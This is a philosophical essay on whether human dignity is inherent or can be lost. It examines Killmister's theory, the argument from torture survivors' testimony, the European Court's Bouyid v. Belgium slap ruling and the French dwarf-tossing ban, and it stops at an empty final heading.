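A person can lose most of their personal or social dignity and later recover it. Their status as a member of the human community is harder to take away. A district attorney who refuses to stand for a judge insults her as a judge, but she remains one. Likewise, a torturer who treats a prisoner as vermin lowers the prisoner's standing by presenting him as less than a full member of the human community, but he remains a member. In the terms of Killmister's 2017 paper, such disrespect affronts the prisoner's dignity but doesn't damage it, because it doesn't make him fall short of any standard.

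Someone can wholly lose status dignity, but only if the community that maintains a social category stops counting them as a member. Killmister allows that a judge who falls far enough below judicial standards may lose her office. She also accepts that a community might never confer dignity on someone, and that people could change the norm of respect for human beings in future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that people can injure, lower or even destroy dignity in all its main senses.

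The camps come closer to this than Abu Ghraib does. Al-Rawi's captors humiliated him in a world where many people thought they had no right to. Améry lived under a government whose laws excluded Jews. In a passage Anderson quotes, he writes that the degradation of the Jews amounted to a threat of death "long before Auschwitz".

### Is the harm anything new?

Killmister says that damage to personal dignity harms a person's agency, because it prevents them from being what they require themselves to be. She describes damage to social dignity as a loss of social standing. Both descriptions are helpful, but they may also support Macklin's view, because a harm to agency sounds like an autonomy harm, and people who lose standing usually get worse jobs and fewer friends, which are welfare harms. Killmister herself raises the worry that respect for personal dignity will collapse into respect for autonomy.

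Suppose a guard orders two prisoners to take off their caps. One doesn't care, while the other believes that going bareheaded is a disgrace. The guard takes the same small amount of control from both, but on Killmister's theory he damages only the second man's personal dignity. So the damage doesn't depend only on how many choices someone loses. Macklin could reply that interfering with a choice restricts a man's autonomy more when the choice matters deeply to him. The second man is also likely to be more upset. Killmister identifies an unusual kind of interference, but the example doesn't prove that damage to dignity is more than interference and distress.

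Killmister's theory also implies that a person can do real harm to someone's dignity and sometimes do nothing wrong. Suppose a racist patient would be ashamed if a black doctor touched him. A hospital that refuses to find him another doctor damages his dignity by his own standards. Killmister accepts this, and says that the hospital is permitted, and perhaps even required, to refuse. This is a serious drawback for a single theory of dignity, since most people would prefer to say that the patient's dignity was never at stake.

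### The argument from fragility

Killmister's reasons for rejecting inherent dignity include an argument from dignity's fragility. It can be laid out as follows.

1. Torture leaves some people with less dignity than they had before.
2. These people are otherwise still what they were, namely human beings who can think and choose.
3. If dignity were inherent, people would keep all of it for as long as they remained what they were.
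4. Therefore, dignity is not inherent.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But the fragility of dignity is only premise 1, which proves nothing about inherence without the other two. This is why Debes writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the possibility of destroying dignity does not *entail* that it isn't inherent. He does find Killmister's argument that fragility counts strongly against inherence persuasive.

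One claim entails another if the first can't possibly be true while the second is false. Telling against something is weaker. If a shop's till is short every Friday, and one assistant works only on Fridays, that tells strongly against him. It doesn't entail that he is a thief, because a supplier who visits on Fridays might be taking the money. How much the evidence should worry the assistant depends on whether there is such a supplier.

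Al-Rawi was lucid enough to explain to a reporter what had happened to him, so his capacity for rational choice had evidently survived, but he had lost the ability to hold his head up. We would expect this pattern if dignity consists in upholding standards and having a place among other people. If dignity instead rests on reason or on being human, he should still have had all of it, and his statement needs some other explanation.

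Premise 1 has a weakness, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who study dignity through attacks on it, as both Killmister and Etinson do, start from the assumption that it can be destroyed. They can't then present its fragility as a finding. Support for the premise has to come from the testimony, which is mixed. Al-Rawi said that he *felt* he had lost his dignity, and Améry, who thought about the question for two decades, said that he didn't know whether a man beaten by the police loses it. Survivors are the best authorities on what torture was like, but it is less obvious that they are authorities on which of the things called "dignity" they lost.

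### Inherent but destructible

The easiest reply is to reject premise 2 for at least some victims. If inherent dignity rests on rational agency, extreme trauma could destroy both, so dignity would be both inherent and fragile. Luban's description of people who lose control of their minds under torture might seem to fit such victims.

This reply fits only the worst cases, and it misidentifies the loss. A man who is screaming and begging can't exercise his reason, but he still has the capacity for it, as he does when he is asleep. Even if he lost that capacity for an hour, he would regain his dignity when it returned. Al-Rawi complains about what came afterwards, when he could reason perfectly well. The reply shows that the two ideas are consistent, which is all Debes claims for it, but it doesn't explain the testimony.

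Someone who grounds dignity in the soul will probably deny that a torturer can destroy it, but can still accept that a torturer can degrade it. Debes mentions the Christian belief that the Fall degraded human dignity. This belief is an objection to premise 3, since it allows people to remain what they are while their inherent dignity suffers. The objection would be stronger if it explained how a torturer could do to one person's dignity what the Fall did to everyone's. A victim might also reasonably feel that torture should degrade the torturer's dignity instead.

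### Having a status and having others honour it

Waldron's distinction between a status and its recognition explains more. He uses it to defend Rousseau's line that man is born free but is everywhere in chains, which Jeremy Bentham called "miserable nonsense". Waldron thinks the line makes sense because people who are free by status may not yet be free in practice.

On this view, al-Rawi's captors stopped honouring his rank, but they couldn't remove it. When he says he lost his dignity, he is like a slave who says he has lost his freedom. Both are telling the truth, and neither has to give up the status he will appeal to in court. Premise 1 would then be true only of dignity in practice, whereas the conclusion is about the underlying rank.

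Waldron thinks that human dignity is an old idea of noble rank which people have extended to everyone. Believers in inherent dignity can still use his distinction, because it doesn't depend on where the rank comes from.

It works better for al-Rawi's captivity than for his return home. A slave whose master frees him has his freedom in every sense. After al-Rawi's release, the people around him could honour his rank again. Nothing he said suggests that his fiancée had refused to, and he broke off the engagement himself. If he had lost only other people's recognition, he should have started to recover it when he was released. Killmister can explain what he still lacked, because a person still has his own standards after his release.

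### Rights that protect a contingent dignity

Several philosophers have tried to combine an inherent dignity with one that people can lose. Pablo Gilabert, whom Killmister discusses, distinguishes status-dignity, the capacities for which everyone is owed respect, from condition-dignity, the extent to which a person can exercise those capacities. Jan-Willem van der Rijt's *Inherent Dignity, Contingent Dignity and Human Rights* (2017) offers a more elaborate combination. He had set out its steps in *The Foundations of the Philosophy of Human Dignity and the Law* (2016).

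He starts from a dilemma. If nothing anyone does can affect our dignity, it is hard to see what human rights protect it from. But if dignity is something people can lose, and human rights depend on it, then those who have lost it have no human rights. Slaves had no dignity in this sense, so we could not condemn what their masters did to them as a violation of human rights.

Van der Rijt resolves the dilemma by comparing a person to a government. Dignity is the status of a moral lawgiver, with legislative, adjudicative and executive parts. Roughly, a person can work out what morality requires, judge particular cases, and act on the verdict. He argues that the legislative and adjudicative parts are inherent because they follow from faculties that every person has as a person. The executive part is always contingent, because other people can prevent someone from acting on their moral beliefs.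 Since moral agents need to express their agency as well as have it, inherent dignity gives them a claim to contingent dignity. Human rights come from inherent dignity, so everyone always has them, and they protect contingent dignity.

This describes the rabbi of Lodz well. The Nazis couldn't stop him from knowing that the scroll was holy or from judging that it was wrong to spit on it. They took away his power to act on that judgment, and made him spit on the scroll, acting on their judgment instead. His inherent dignity also made their treatment of him an outrage.

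Killmister's objection to Gilabert is also a problem for this account. She says that imprisoning someone, which prevents them from exercising their capacities, is a very different harm from leaving them naked on a hospital trolley. People readily say that the patient on the trolley has lost dignity. Van der Rijt can answer that executive status concerns moral beliefs in particular, but this doesn't help much. An ordinary prison sentence stops a man from visiting his sick mother, which he may consider his duty, while the patient on the trolley may still be able to act on all her moral beliefs. Executive status seems to explain the harm of coercion better than the harm of indignity.

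Even so, someone can accept the objection and keep the general idea by choosing a different contingent part. Coghlan thinks that alienable and inalienable dignity depend on each other for their meaning. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* suggests that because our human dignity is inalienable, our personal dignity should not be alienated. One could even use Killmister's own personal and social dignity as the contingent part.

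That last possibility shows that the argument from fragility proves little by itself. Torture makes people break norms that they or their communities hold dear, and so makes them less dignified. But on Killmister's own theory, how dignified someone is and whether they belong to the human community are separate matters, just as a judge's conduct is separate from her office. Al-Rawi still belonged to the human community. The declarations apply the word "inherent" to that status, not to success in living up to standards. Someone could accept everything Killmister says about shame and standing and still believe that every human being has the status by nature.

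Killmister answers that dividing dignity into two kinds makes people neglect the kind that can be destroyed, because they come to see it as a trivial leftover from the days of honour. That is a fair warning, but a theorist can heed it and still keep the division. Her better argument against inherent status, which doesn't depend on torture, is that nobody has found a natural feature that all human beings share and that explains why they command respect.

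### What people owe to someone stripped of dignity

If dignity can be destroyed, ugly consequences can follow. Suppose people owe a man respect because he has dignity, and a week of torture destroys it. The guard who takes over on the eighth day would then owe him less than the first guard did, and a torturer could reduce what he owes his victim by torturing him more thoroughly.

For personal and social dignity, Killmister can block this conclusion with her example of the two judges. The respect someone commands comes from membership and doesn't vary with how well they uphold the standards. A man forced by guards to crawl and beg is less dignified in her sense, but he is still a member of the human community, and the guard on the eighth day owes him everything the first guard did.

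Killmister has more difficulty when a community withdraws someone's membership. If respect depends on membership, and enough people decide that Jews aren't part of the human community, it seems that nobody owes Jews the respect due to human beings. Killmister can reply that people elsewhere did count them as human. But she describes the global human community as a fact about "our current world", and it isn't clear how much of one existed in 1943, five years before the Universal Declaration. If no such community existed, her theory implies that the prisoners had no human dignity for the camps to violate.

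A defender could point to the many people at the time who already thought that every human being counted. That might well be enough for Améry, but it wouldn't help in an imaginary world where the Nazis had won and everyone had come to agree with them.

Even in that world, Killmister wouldn't have to approve of the camps. She says many of the wrongs in torture have nothing to do with dignity, and the prisoners would still suffer pain, terror and death. The victors could also be wrong to exclude anyone from the community, although dignity can't be the reason on a theory that derives respect from membership. Her account would miss only the complaint that the guards were treating the prisoners as less than they were. Van der Rijt wants to preserve that complaint by refusing to let rights depend on contingent dignity.

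Killmister admits that her account would better satisfy the demand for universal respect if it could base that respect on an intrinsic feature that nobody can lose. She doesn't think any account can do this, because the usual candidates leave some people out. If dignity rests on reason, for example, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities lack it. Some philosophers reply that these people belong to a rational kind, just as a green banana belongs to a yellow kind of fruit. Killmister accepts this classification but rejects the moral conclusion drawn from it. If bananas deserved special treatment for being yellow, it wouldn't follow that green ones deserved it too.

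Both views therefore risk leaving someone unprotected. If dignity rests on reason, Nora has none in any society. If it rests on membership, she has dignity wherever people include her, but a prisoner in a world that has excluded him has none. Killmister accepts the second risk and is reassured that all human beings are members today. That is a reasonable description of the present, but people appeal to human dignity most urgently when a society has started to exclude someone, which is when a dignity that depends on inclusion is weakest.

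## A police officer's slap: how dignity can be violated when nothing is lost

Because a slap does so little damage, it is easier to study than torture, where the damage to dignity is hard to separate from the rest.

In December 2003, 17-year-old Saïd Bouyid had forgotten his keys and was ringing the bell of his family's home, next to the local police station in Saint-Josse-ten-Noode, a district of Brussels. On Saïd's account, a plain-clothes policeman asked for his identity card, and Saïd asked to see the policeman's credentials. The policeman grabbed him by the jacket, tearing it, took him into the station and slapped him in the face when he protested. Eleven weeks later, an officer at the same station was questioning Saïd's older brother Mohamed about a row with another driver. The officer told Mohamed not to lean on his desk, then slapped him.

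These accounts come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015). A doctor found reddening on Saïd's left cheek and in his ear canal, and bruising on Mohamed's left cheek. Both officers denied everything, and the Belgian courts dropped the case. At the hearing in Strasbourg, the Belgian government raised the possibility that the brothers had slapped themselves.

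### Degrading treatment in European law

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, with no exceptions even in a public emergency. But the ban only covers ill-treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity, which depends on factors such as how long it lasted, its effects on the victim, the victim's age and health, and the motive behind it.

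Severe ill-treatment usually involves bodily injury or intense suffering, but treatment can be degrading without either if it humiliates someone in a way that shows a lack of respect for their human dignity or diminishes it. The person responsible need not have intended the humiliation, and it may be enough that the victim is humiliated in his own eyes. The Court first explicitly connected the ban with dignity in *Tyrer*, a 1978 case about a boy whom the Isle of Man authorities had birched. He suffered no severe or lasting physical effects, but the Court held that the authorities had assaulted his dignity by treating him as an object in their power.

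In 2013, a Chamber of seven judges unanimously found that Belgium had not violated Article 3. They didn't decide whether the slaps had happened, because they thought the brothers would lose either way. Even if the slaps had happened, the judges reasoned, each was an isolated act by an officer exasperated by the brothers' disrespectful or provocative behaviour. Neither officer was trying to extract a confession, the family and the police were already on bad terms, and there were no serious or long-term effects. The judges called such slaps unacceptable, but did not think they were humiliating enough to be degrading.

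The brothers asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, which ruled in their favour by fourteen votes to three in September 2015. Smet (2015), in *Bouyid v. Belgium*, called this outcome somewhat surprising after the earlier unanimous ruling against them.

The majority relied mainly on the general rule that when police officers use physical force that a person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary, they diminish that person's dignity and violate Article 3, "whatever the impact on the person in question". Belgium had denied the slaps, which the Court considered proven, and had never claimed that they were necessary.

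The judges added that even a single unpremeditated slap is a serious attack on dignity when an officer inflicts it on someone entirely under his control. It strikes the face, the part of the body that expresses a person's individuality and social identity, and highlights the officer's superiority over someone he has a duty to protect. They considered provocation irrelevant. Because the injuries were minor, the judges classed the treatment as degrading but not as inhuman or torture, and awarded each brother 5,000 euros. They also held, unanimously, that Belgium had failed to investigate properly.

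### What the slap diminished

The judgment quotes several treaties that call dignity inherent, but the judges never use that word in their own reasoning. They write that unnecessary force "diminishes" dignity, and elsewhere that the officers undermined, attacked or interfered with it. The dissenting judges complained, with some justification, that the majority never explained how to understand dignity.

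The claim that a slap "diminishes" dignity makes more sense as a claim about violation or, in Waldron's terms, about a failure to honour a status that the brothers kept. If a slap used up some of a person's dignity, the police would have less of it to respect each time they hit the same man. On the violation reading, a brief act can violate an inherent dignity without reducing it.

This doesn't yet explain what was so bad about the slap. Suppose Mohamed had stood up too quickly and bruised his cheek on a filing cabinet, which hurt just as much. Or suppose the officer had pinned his arms for a minute to stop him hitting a colleague, which would have restricted him more than the slap did. Neither event would have affected his dignity. The slap differs from both in what it expressed about him.

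### Margalit's paradox

The officer expressed, roughly, that Mohamed didn't count for much. In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit discusses this kind of treatment as humiliation, which he thinks people suffer when they have a sound reason to think their self-respect injured. He argues that a decent society is one whose institutions don't humiliate people. In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (2012), Steven Lukes sees several difficulties in making one concept cover so many kinds of mistreatment. Margalit holds that only human beings can humiliate, though they need not mean to. He thinks that people who find old age or ugliness humiliating are using the word in a secondary, metaphorical sense. Etinson disagrees, and points out that many people regard the memory loss of dementia as a terrible humiliation.

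For Margalit, humiliating someone typically means rejecting them as a human being, by treating them as if they were an animal, an object or something subhuman. But this only works on human beings. The Nazis in Lodz could not have humiliated a dog by making it spit on a Torah scroll, because the dog would not have understood what they were doing to it. The humiliator therefore relies on his victim's humanity while denying it. Margalit compares him to Hegel's master, who wants his slave to acknowledge his superiority but thinks too little of the slave to value the acknowledgement.

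The officer who slapped Mohamed was in this position. In the Court's view, he was reacting to an attitude he saw as disrespectful, and only a person can be disrespectful.

The seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf thought that the most effective answer to an arrogant man was usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The reason may be that, on Darwall's reading (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), anyone who addresses another person directly implicitly treats them as a responsible being, even when insulting them.

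If the humiliator has to treat his victim as human, he is more plausibly denying the victim's moral standing than the victim's membership in the species. In *Torture*, Maier argues that torture violates dignity by denying the victim's moral standing, and that the wrong lies in a perverted moral relationship between torturer and victim. A torturer who exploits his prisoner's fears and loyalties knows that the prisoner has them, but he may still refuse to treat anything the prisoner says as a moral claim on him.

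Saïd's account of his arrest describes the same asymmetry on a far smaller scale. The officer demanded Saïd's identification, Saïd demanded the officer's in return, and the officer seized him. The officer treated Saïd as someone who had to answer for himself but could not ask others to do the same. These two attitudes are consistent, because being able to answer questions is different from having the right to ask them.

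It is still puzzling that denying someone's standing should affect them, since denying a fact doesn't change it.

### Real and apparent loss of worth

The American philosopher Jean Hampton offered a solution in her 1992 paper *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs*. Following Kant, she held that all human beings have an equal worth that nobody can lower. But people can act in ways that represent someone as worth less than they are. Hampton kept the word "degradation" for a real loss of worth, which she thought wrongdoers never bring about, and used "diminishment" for the appearance of one. (The Court's statement that unnecessary force "diminishes" dignity is easier to accept in her sense than in the ordinary one.)

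The distinction also makes Margalit's paradox less troubling. A humiliator only has to make his victim appear subhuman, without making him so or even believing that he is. The victim's understanding helps with this, because the victim can see how he is being made to look.

Hampton called the resulting damage a moral injury. Roughly, a wrongdoer inflicts a moral injury when the meaning of his action damages people's acknowledgement of the victim's worth, or the victim's ability to live as someone of that worth. The wrongdoer need not put that meaning into words, as with the expressive harms in Etinson's examples of theft and killing.

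Hampton distinguished moral injuries from harms, by which she meant losses to such things as a person's body, state of mind, plans or property. Money can often make up for a harm, but a moral injury calls for something that contradicts the false message. She thought this was the purpose of retributive punishment. The brothers' mother seems to have wanted something similar. When she and Mohamed got home from the station, she rang a police superintendent and asked him to persuade the officer to apologise, although an apology would not have eased any physical pain.

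### When a false message does harm

Whether a false message about someone's worth harms them depends on how other people respond to it. If one shopkeeper wrongly calls a banknote a forgery, its owner can still spend it next door. But the owner can't buy bread with it if every shopkeeper in town refuses it, even though the note is still genuine.

A drunk who shouts at a woman in the street that she is vermin has insulted her, but her life may go on exactly as before. She may lose friends and work if her neighbours believe him, and she may lose her confidence if she comes to believe him herself. These losses are harms to her welfare, and they depend on someone believing what he said.

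That doesn't seem to be the main problem in *Bouyid*. Saïd said he was alone with the officer, so there were no neighbours to persuade. The Court also didn't suppose that either brother came to think himself worth less. It observed that victims know such a slap is unlawful, and that knowing this may make them feel powerless and unjustly treated. People feel this way when they are sure the message is false but can do nothing about it.

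The officer's power matters here. His slap conveyed, more or less, that he could hit Mohamed and Mohamed could do nothing about it. This was false as a claim about Mohamed's rights but accurate about the next few minutes. Améry thought that a person who can hit back can repair the breach, but Mohamed would probably have ended up in a cell if he had tried. People normally call the police for protection from an assault, but Mohamed's assailant was a police officer in a police station. Saïd's complaint then spent almost five years in the Belgian system, and no court there tried either officer for the slaps.

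So besides hurting the brothers' feelings, the officers undermined the protection that the brothers' standing should have given them in practice. But a sceptic like Macklin can explain this without mentioning dignity, because someone at another person's mercy has lost security and control over his life, which are matters of welfare and autonomy.

If a superintendent had walked in at once, suspended the officer and apologised, Mohamed would have lost hardly anything, but the officer would still have wronged him. This suggests that the false message is not in itself a harm in Feinberg's sense of a setback to someone's interests. It is an insult, though a more serious one than the word usually implies. Hampton could accept this, since she distinguished moral injuries from harms.

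### From a slight to a violation

Hampton's account leaves unclear how serious an insult must be to violate dignity. She thought that wrongdoing in general represents the victim as worth less than the wrongdoer. If so, the thief who takes Sheila's ordinary bicycle also inflicts a moral injury, and a violation of dignity is hard to distinguish from any other wrong.

For Etinson, an act violates dignity only if it attacks someone's basic status as an equal, which the defeated athlete's humiliation does not do. It isn't obvious that a slap attacks that status. Debes writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that slapping someone certainly affronts their status in some sense, and perhaps always their social rank, but not necessarily their human dignity. Duelling supports him. A gentleman who hit his servant did not expect a challenge. A slap between gentlemen was a grave insult, but it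 could lead to a challenge, which treated the other man as an equal.

The judgment does not contradict Debes, because the judges ruled only on how the police may treat people. Some of their reasoning applies more widely, though, since the face expresses a person's individuality whoever slaps it. If that alone determined whether a blow violates human dignity, a woman who slapped her unfaithful husband at a party would violate his, and a policeman who needlessly shoved a suspect in the back might not violate the suspect's. But the Court's general rule covers the shove, so the officer's relationship to the person he hits must matter more than where the blow lands.

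This helps with a difficulty for Etinson, who says little about how to tell which standing an act attacks. The officer might claim that he only put Mohamed in his place as an insolent interviewee. A defeated athlete can still go home as everyone's equal, and the unfaithful husband can leave the party or call the police. But inside a police station, a person's standing as an equal citizen depends heavily on whether officers obey the laws that protect him. An officer who hits him unnecessarily disregards that standing, even if he was reacting only to the man's elbows on his desk.

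Manfred Nowak, then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on Torture, suggests something similar in his foreword to the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues. He thinks experiencing absolute powerlessness makes victims of slavery, torture and rape feel that they have lost their dignity. The brothers' powerlessness was much briefer and far from absolute, but it is the best reason for placing the slaps on the same scale as those abuses.

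Power matters to dignity when someone uses it without justification against a person who can't easily leave, answer back or get help. Having power over someone isn't enough to violate their dignity, since an officer who lawfully handcuffs a violent man has it too. These conditions are a matter of degree, and they don't apply only to the police. A nurse who slaps a bedridden patient seems closer to the officer who slaps someone than to the woman at the party.

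The Court also remarked that humiliation in the victim's own eyes may be enough, which is less helpful. If feeling humiliated were enough by itself, a curt question would count as degrading treatment whenever a touchy suspect felt humiliated by it. Etinson rejects the view that feelings are decisive, because people sometimes perceive an insult where there is none. He also worries that Margalit's "sound reason" puts a burden on victims, who would often be better off feeling no shame. He prefers to say that victims have permission to feel humiliated. In *Bouyid*, the brothers had that permission because the force used against them was unjustified, whether or not they felt humiliated.

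### The worry about trivialising Article 3

The three dissenters, Judges De Gaetano, Lemmens and Mahoney, accepted that the officers had slapped the brothers, that this was unacceptable, and that unnecessary force by the police diminishes human dignity. But they denied that every interference with dignity is degrading treatment. Earlier judgments had held that unnecessary police force infringes Article 3 "in principle", which the dissenters took to allow for exceptions in less serious cases. There was some precedent for reserving the article for grave cases. In 1973, the European Commission of Human Rights had said that the ban on degrading treatment was meant to prevent "particularly serious" interferences with dignity.

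The dissenters feared that the ruling would trivialise findings under Article 3. The Court had dealt with far worse police violence, and they asked what impact a finding could still have if one slap was enough. They also thought the standard unrealistic, because people sometimes provoke police officers into losing their temper. In their view, national courts should decide whether an officer's behaviour was excusable.

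The majority answered that nobody's conduct can justify degrading treatment. Etinson mentions, without defending it, the possibility that some people deserve humiliation, for example as a punishment, but nobody deserves degradation. This distinction would support the majority, but it doesn't fully answer the dissenters, who agreed that the ban on degrading treatment was absolute but didn't think it covered these slaps.

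Calling many things degrading could weaken the word, but the Court can still mark differences in seriousness, as it did when it declined to call the slaps inhuman. A 2020 comment from the University of Birmingham suggests the disagreement rested on the idea that a wrong the law forbids absolutely must also be exceptional. But a wrong can be forbidden absolutely and still be common, as lying under oath is. The Human Rights Centre at Ghent University, which intervened in the case, told the Court that slapping was virtually routine in some Brussels police stations. Officers used the flat of the hand to leave as few marks as possible.

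That detail is a good argument against measuring degradation by injury, since such a test would favour officers who know how to hit people discreetly. (The Court's rules of evidence have a similar weakness. It presumes ill-treatment only if people leave police control with marks on them, so the brothers might have lost if the officers had slapped them more carefully.)

The dissenters raised a harder question in a footnote. Article 3 can prevent a state from deporting someone to a country where he risks treatment that it forbids, and they asked whether it would now prevent deportation to a country where he risked a single slap. If so, governments could deport hardly anyone. If not, the majority needs to explain why a slap that violates Article 3 in Brussels matters less when it is likely to happen abroad.

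One possible explanation is that an officer who slaps a man shows contempt for him, while a government that deports him despite a small risk that someone else will slap him does not necessarily do so. If the wrong lies mainly in the contempt, this difference would justify a higher threshold for deportations. But it would also make Article 3's protection against a slap depend on which official delivers it, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the ban is absolute.

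## The dwarf-tossing ban: dignity against autonomy

Unlike the Bouyid brothers, who had not agreed to be slapped, Manuel Wackenheim agreed to be thrown. Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf tossing" shows at discotheques in July 1991. He wore protective gear and let customers throw him short distances onto an air bed. He objected to the bans that later put him out of work. These facts come from the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), which ended a dispute that had lasted almost eleven years.

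In October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a dwarf-tossing show at a local club. A month later the Interior Ministry called for such bans throughout France, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence soon issued one. Wackenheim and the company that employed him challenged both bans in court and won. The Versailles court held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor couldn't ban it without a special local reason. The Marseille court held that the show didn't affront human dignity at all.

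France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat, overturned both rulings. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), it reasoned that mayors may act to protect public order, which includes respect for human dignity. It held that the show undermined dignity "by its very object" because it used a disabled person, "presented as such", as a missile. A mayor could therefore ban it in any town, even though Wackenheim had protection against injury and took part "willingly and for reward".

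The company then stopped the shows. Wackenheim complained to the UN committee that there was no work for dwarfs in France, and that his job was not an affront to dignity because "dignity consists in having a job". The committee dismissed all his complaints except discrimination without deciding whether they were justified. It rejected the one about private life, for example, because he had never raised it in the French courts. It found no discrimination, reasoning that France had singled out people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and had shown that the ban was necessary for public order. The European Commission of Human Rights had already refused to hear his case in 1996, so no international body decided whether France had wronged him by overriding his choice.

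### Whose dignity the judges meant

The French judges wrote of "the dignity of the human person" without saying which person they meant. The best guide to their thinking is the opinion that Patrick Frydman wrote for them as government commissioner, who despite the title was an independent member of the court advising his colleagues. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, described customers, more or less drunk, taking turns to grab Wackenheim by a handle as if he were a suitcase. He thought this reduced a person to an object. He rejected the comparison with a circus's human cannonball, partly because spectators rather than professional performers did the throwing in dwarf-tossing shows.

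His opinion contains two defences of the ban, that it protected Wackenheim himself and that it protected everyone else with dwarfism. Wackenheim thought the ban was the real attack on his dignity.

### Whether he could waive his own protection

Under the first defence, Wackenheim's consent made no difference. Frydman called dignity an absolute concept that could not give way to anyone's personal opinion of it. He compared Wackenheim to a victim who submits to violence, which the criminal courts still punish. He thought Wackenheim's wages made matters worse, since dignity should not be for sale. He answered the complaint that the state was protecting a man from himself by noting that seat belt and helmet laws already did this.

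These comparisons are circular. A seat belt prevents injuries that the driver would regret, and Wackenheim's padding was there to prevent the same kind of injury. To count degradation as a further injury, one must already assume that it harms a man who sees nothing wrong with it.

There is something to be said for that. Consent can release another person from a duty, and it can also change what their act expresses. If an actor agrees to a scene in which a colleague spits at him, the spitting expresses no contempt for him, because both of them are pretending. But now suppose that a stuntman lets someone push him down a flight of stairs, and the person who turns up to do it despises stuntmen. The stuntman has permitted the push, but his permission doesn't turn the other man's contempt into respect. (People who ask a chatbot to insult them raise a related question.)

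So the customers could have degraded Wackenheim even with his permission, if they held him in contempt or their conduct expressed contempt. Frydman was sure their conduct did express it, and believed the show appealed to an obscure feeling that some people are second-rate human beings. But he thought most spectators were unaware of this feeling. He quoted none of them, and some may have admired Wackenheim's nerve.

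Even if the show degraded him, it doesn't follow that a mayor could stop it. One possible argument for stopping it appeals to duties to oneself. Kant believed that people owe it to themselves not to be servile, and warned them against flattering, begging and even kneeling to venerate heavenly objects. Peonidis (2020), in *Making Sense of Dignity*, quotes these warnings and agrees that people can compromise their own dignity. But he points out that they then breach only a duty to themselves, and that others may warn and advise them but must keep respecting them. He adds that even if prostitution violates the dignity of sex workers, this can't be the only reason for prohibiting it. The same would presumably apply to dwarf tossing.

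The idea of a duty to oneself is puzzling. A creditor can cancel a debt, so someone who owes himself a duty could apparently cancel it at will. Kantians answer that he owes the duty to the humanity in his own person, which isn't his private property. If they are right, Wackenheim couldn't waive the duty, but the mayor still needed some authority to enforce it. Kant himself classed the duty to avoid servility as a duty of virtue, which he thought nobody could force another person to fulfil.

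In extreme cases, the law does limit what people can do to themselves. No decent court would enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery. But refusing to enforce a contract is much milder than banning what it covers. A French court could have refused to make Wackenheim perform on a night when he had changed his mind and still let him perform on all the others.

### Other people with dwarfism

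Wackenheim's consent is much less of a problem for the second defence, because he could give up his own claim but not those of other people with dwarfism. Frydman argued that accepting that consent would put one man's advantage above the need to prevent "the humiliation of an entire community". A French association of people of small stature had protested that the public would have been unanimously outraged if the performer had been an animal. Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress who has dwarfism, also condemned the shows.

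This defence also explains why the judges stressed that the show presented its performer *as* a disabled person. The UN committee thought the ban covered only people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown. Frydman's reasoning is more convincing. He accepted that low weight made the shows possible, but thought their main attraction was the sight of dwarfism, which the publicity advertised. If only weight had mattered, the company could have looked for a small jockey.

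On this view, the harm is mainly expressive. Neither the judges nor Frydman cited evidence that anyone had treated other people with dwarfism worse after watching a show, and a defence based on what the show expressed doesn't need any. But without such evidence, it is hard to say where bans on these grounds should stop. Comedians often play on stereotypes of their own communities, and some members of those communities hate it. The committee acknowledged that France might have had similar grounds for banning other activities it allowed, but didn't think this made the ban discriminatory.

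The ban's burdens were also badly distributed, since Wackenheim, a member of the group it was supposed to help, lost his living, while the spectators lost only an evening's entertainment. He remarked that the Interior Minister would have trouble finding him another job, because the police, whom the minister oversaw, had a minimum height requirement. A government that wanted to raise the standing of people with dwarfism might have started by changing that requirement. These points don't refute the second defence, but they suggest that anyone who relied on it owed Wackenheim some help finding other work.

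### The ban as the indignity

Before he joined the company, Wackenheim was lonely and unemployed. The shows gave him colleagues, 20,000 francs a month and, by his own account, his first real ambitions. Frydman admitted that this was morally embarrassing, but didn't think it affected the argument. Wackenheim's lawyer later asked the UN committee whether courts should now rule on citizens' happiness.

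Wackenheim made two complaints, and the one about losing his job is weaker as a complaint about dignity. If dignity consisted in having a job, the unemployed would have none, and every bankrupt employer would violate the dignity of its whole staff. Killmister's theory, on which people have personal dignity by upholding their own standards, supports a more careful version of the complaint. Wackenheim saw nothing shameful in letting people throw him, and he was evidently proud to earn his living. By his own standards, the ban damaged his personal dignity but the show didn't. By many of his neighbours' standards, the show probably damaged his social dignity. Killmister's theory is therefore compatible with what both sides said, but it doesn't settle which kind of dignity the mayor should have protected.

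His other complaint was that the state had overridden his choice. Not every law that does this for a person's own good is an indignity, since hardly anyone feels degraded by having to wear a seat belt. But seat belt laws apply to officials too, and they don't imply that anyone is wrong about what is degrading. The first defence of the ban implies that Wackenheim was wrong about his own dignity and that officials knew better, which he could reasonably find insulting.

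If the mayor imposed the ban to protect other people, as the second defence holds, it cast no doubt on Wackenheim's judgment and restricted him roughly as a noise rule restricts a drummer. Whether the ban was an indignity could therefore depend on the mayor's reason for imposing it, just as failing to visit one's mother in hospital can be callous or considerate depending on the reason.

One commentary, *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, presents the case as a clash between dignity-focused and agency-focused ideas of human rights. That describes the result well enough, but Wackenheim believed that respect for his dignity required the state to let him work.

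### Macklin's equation

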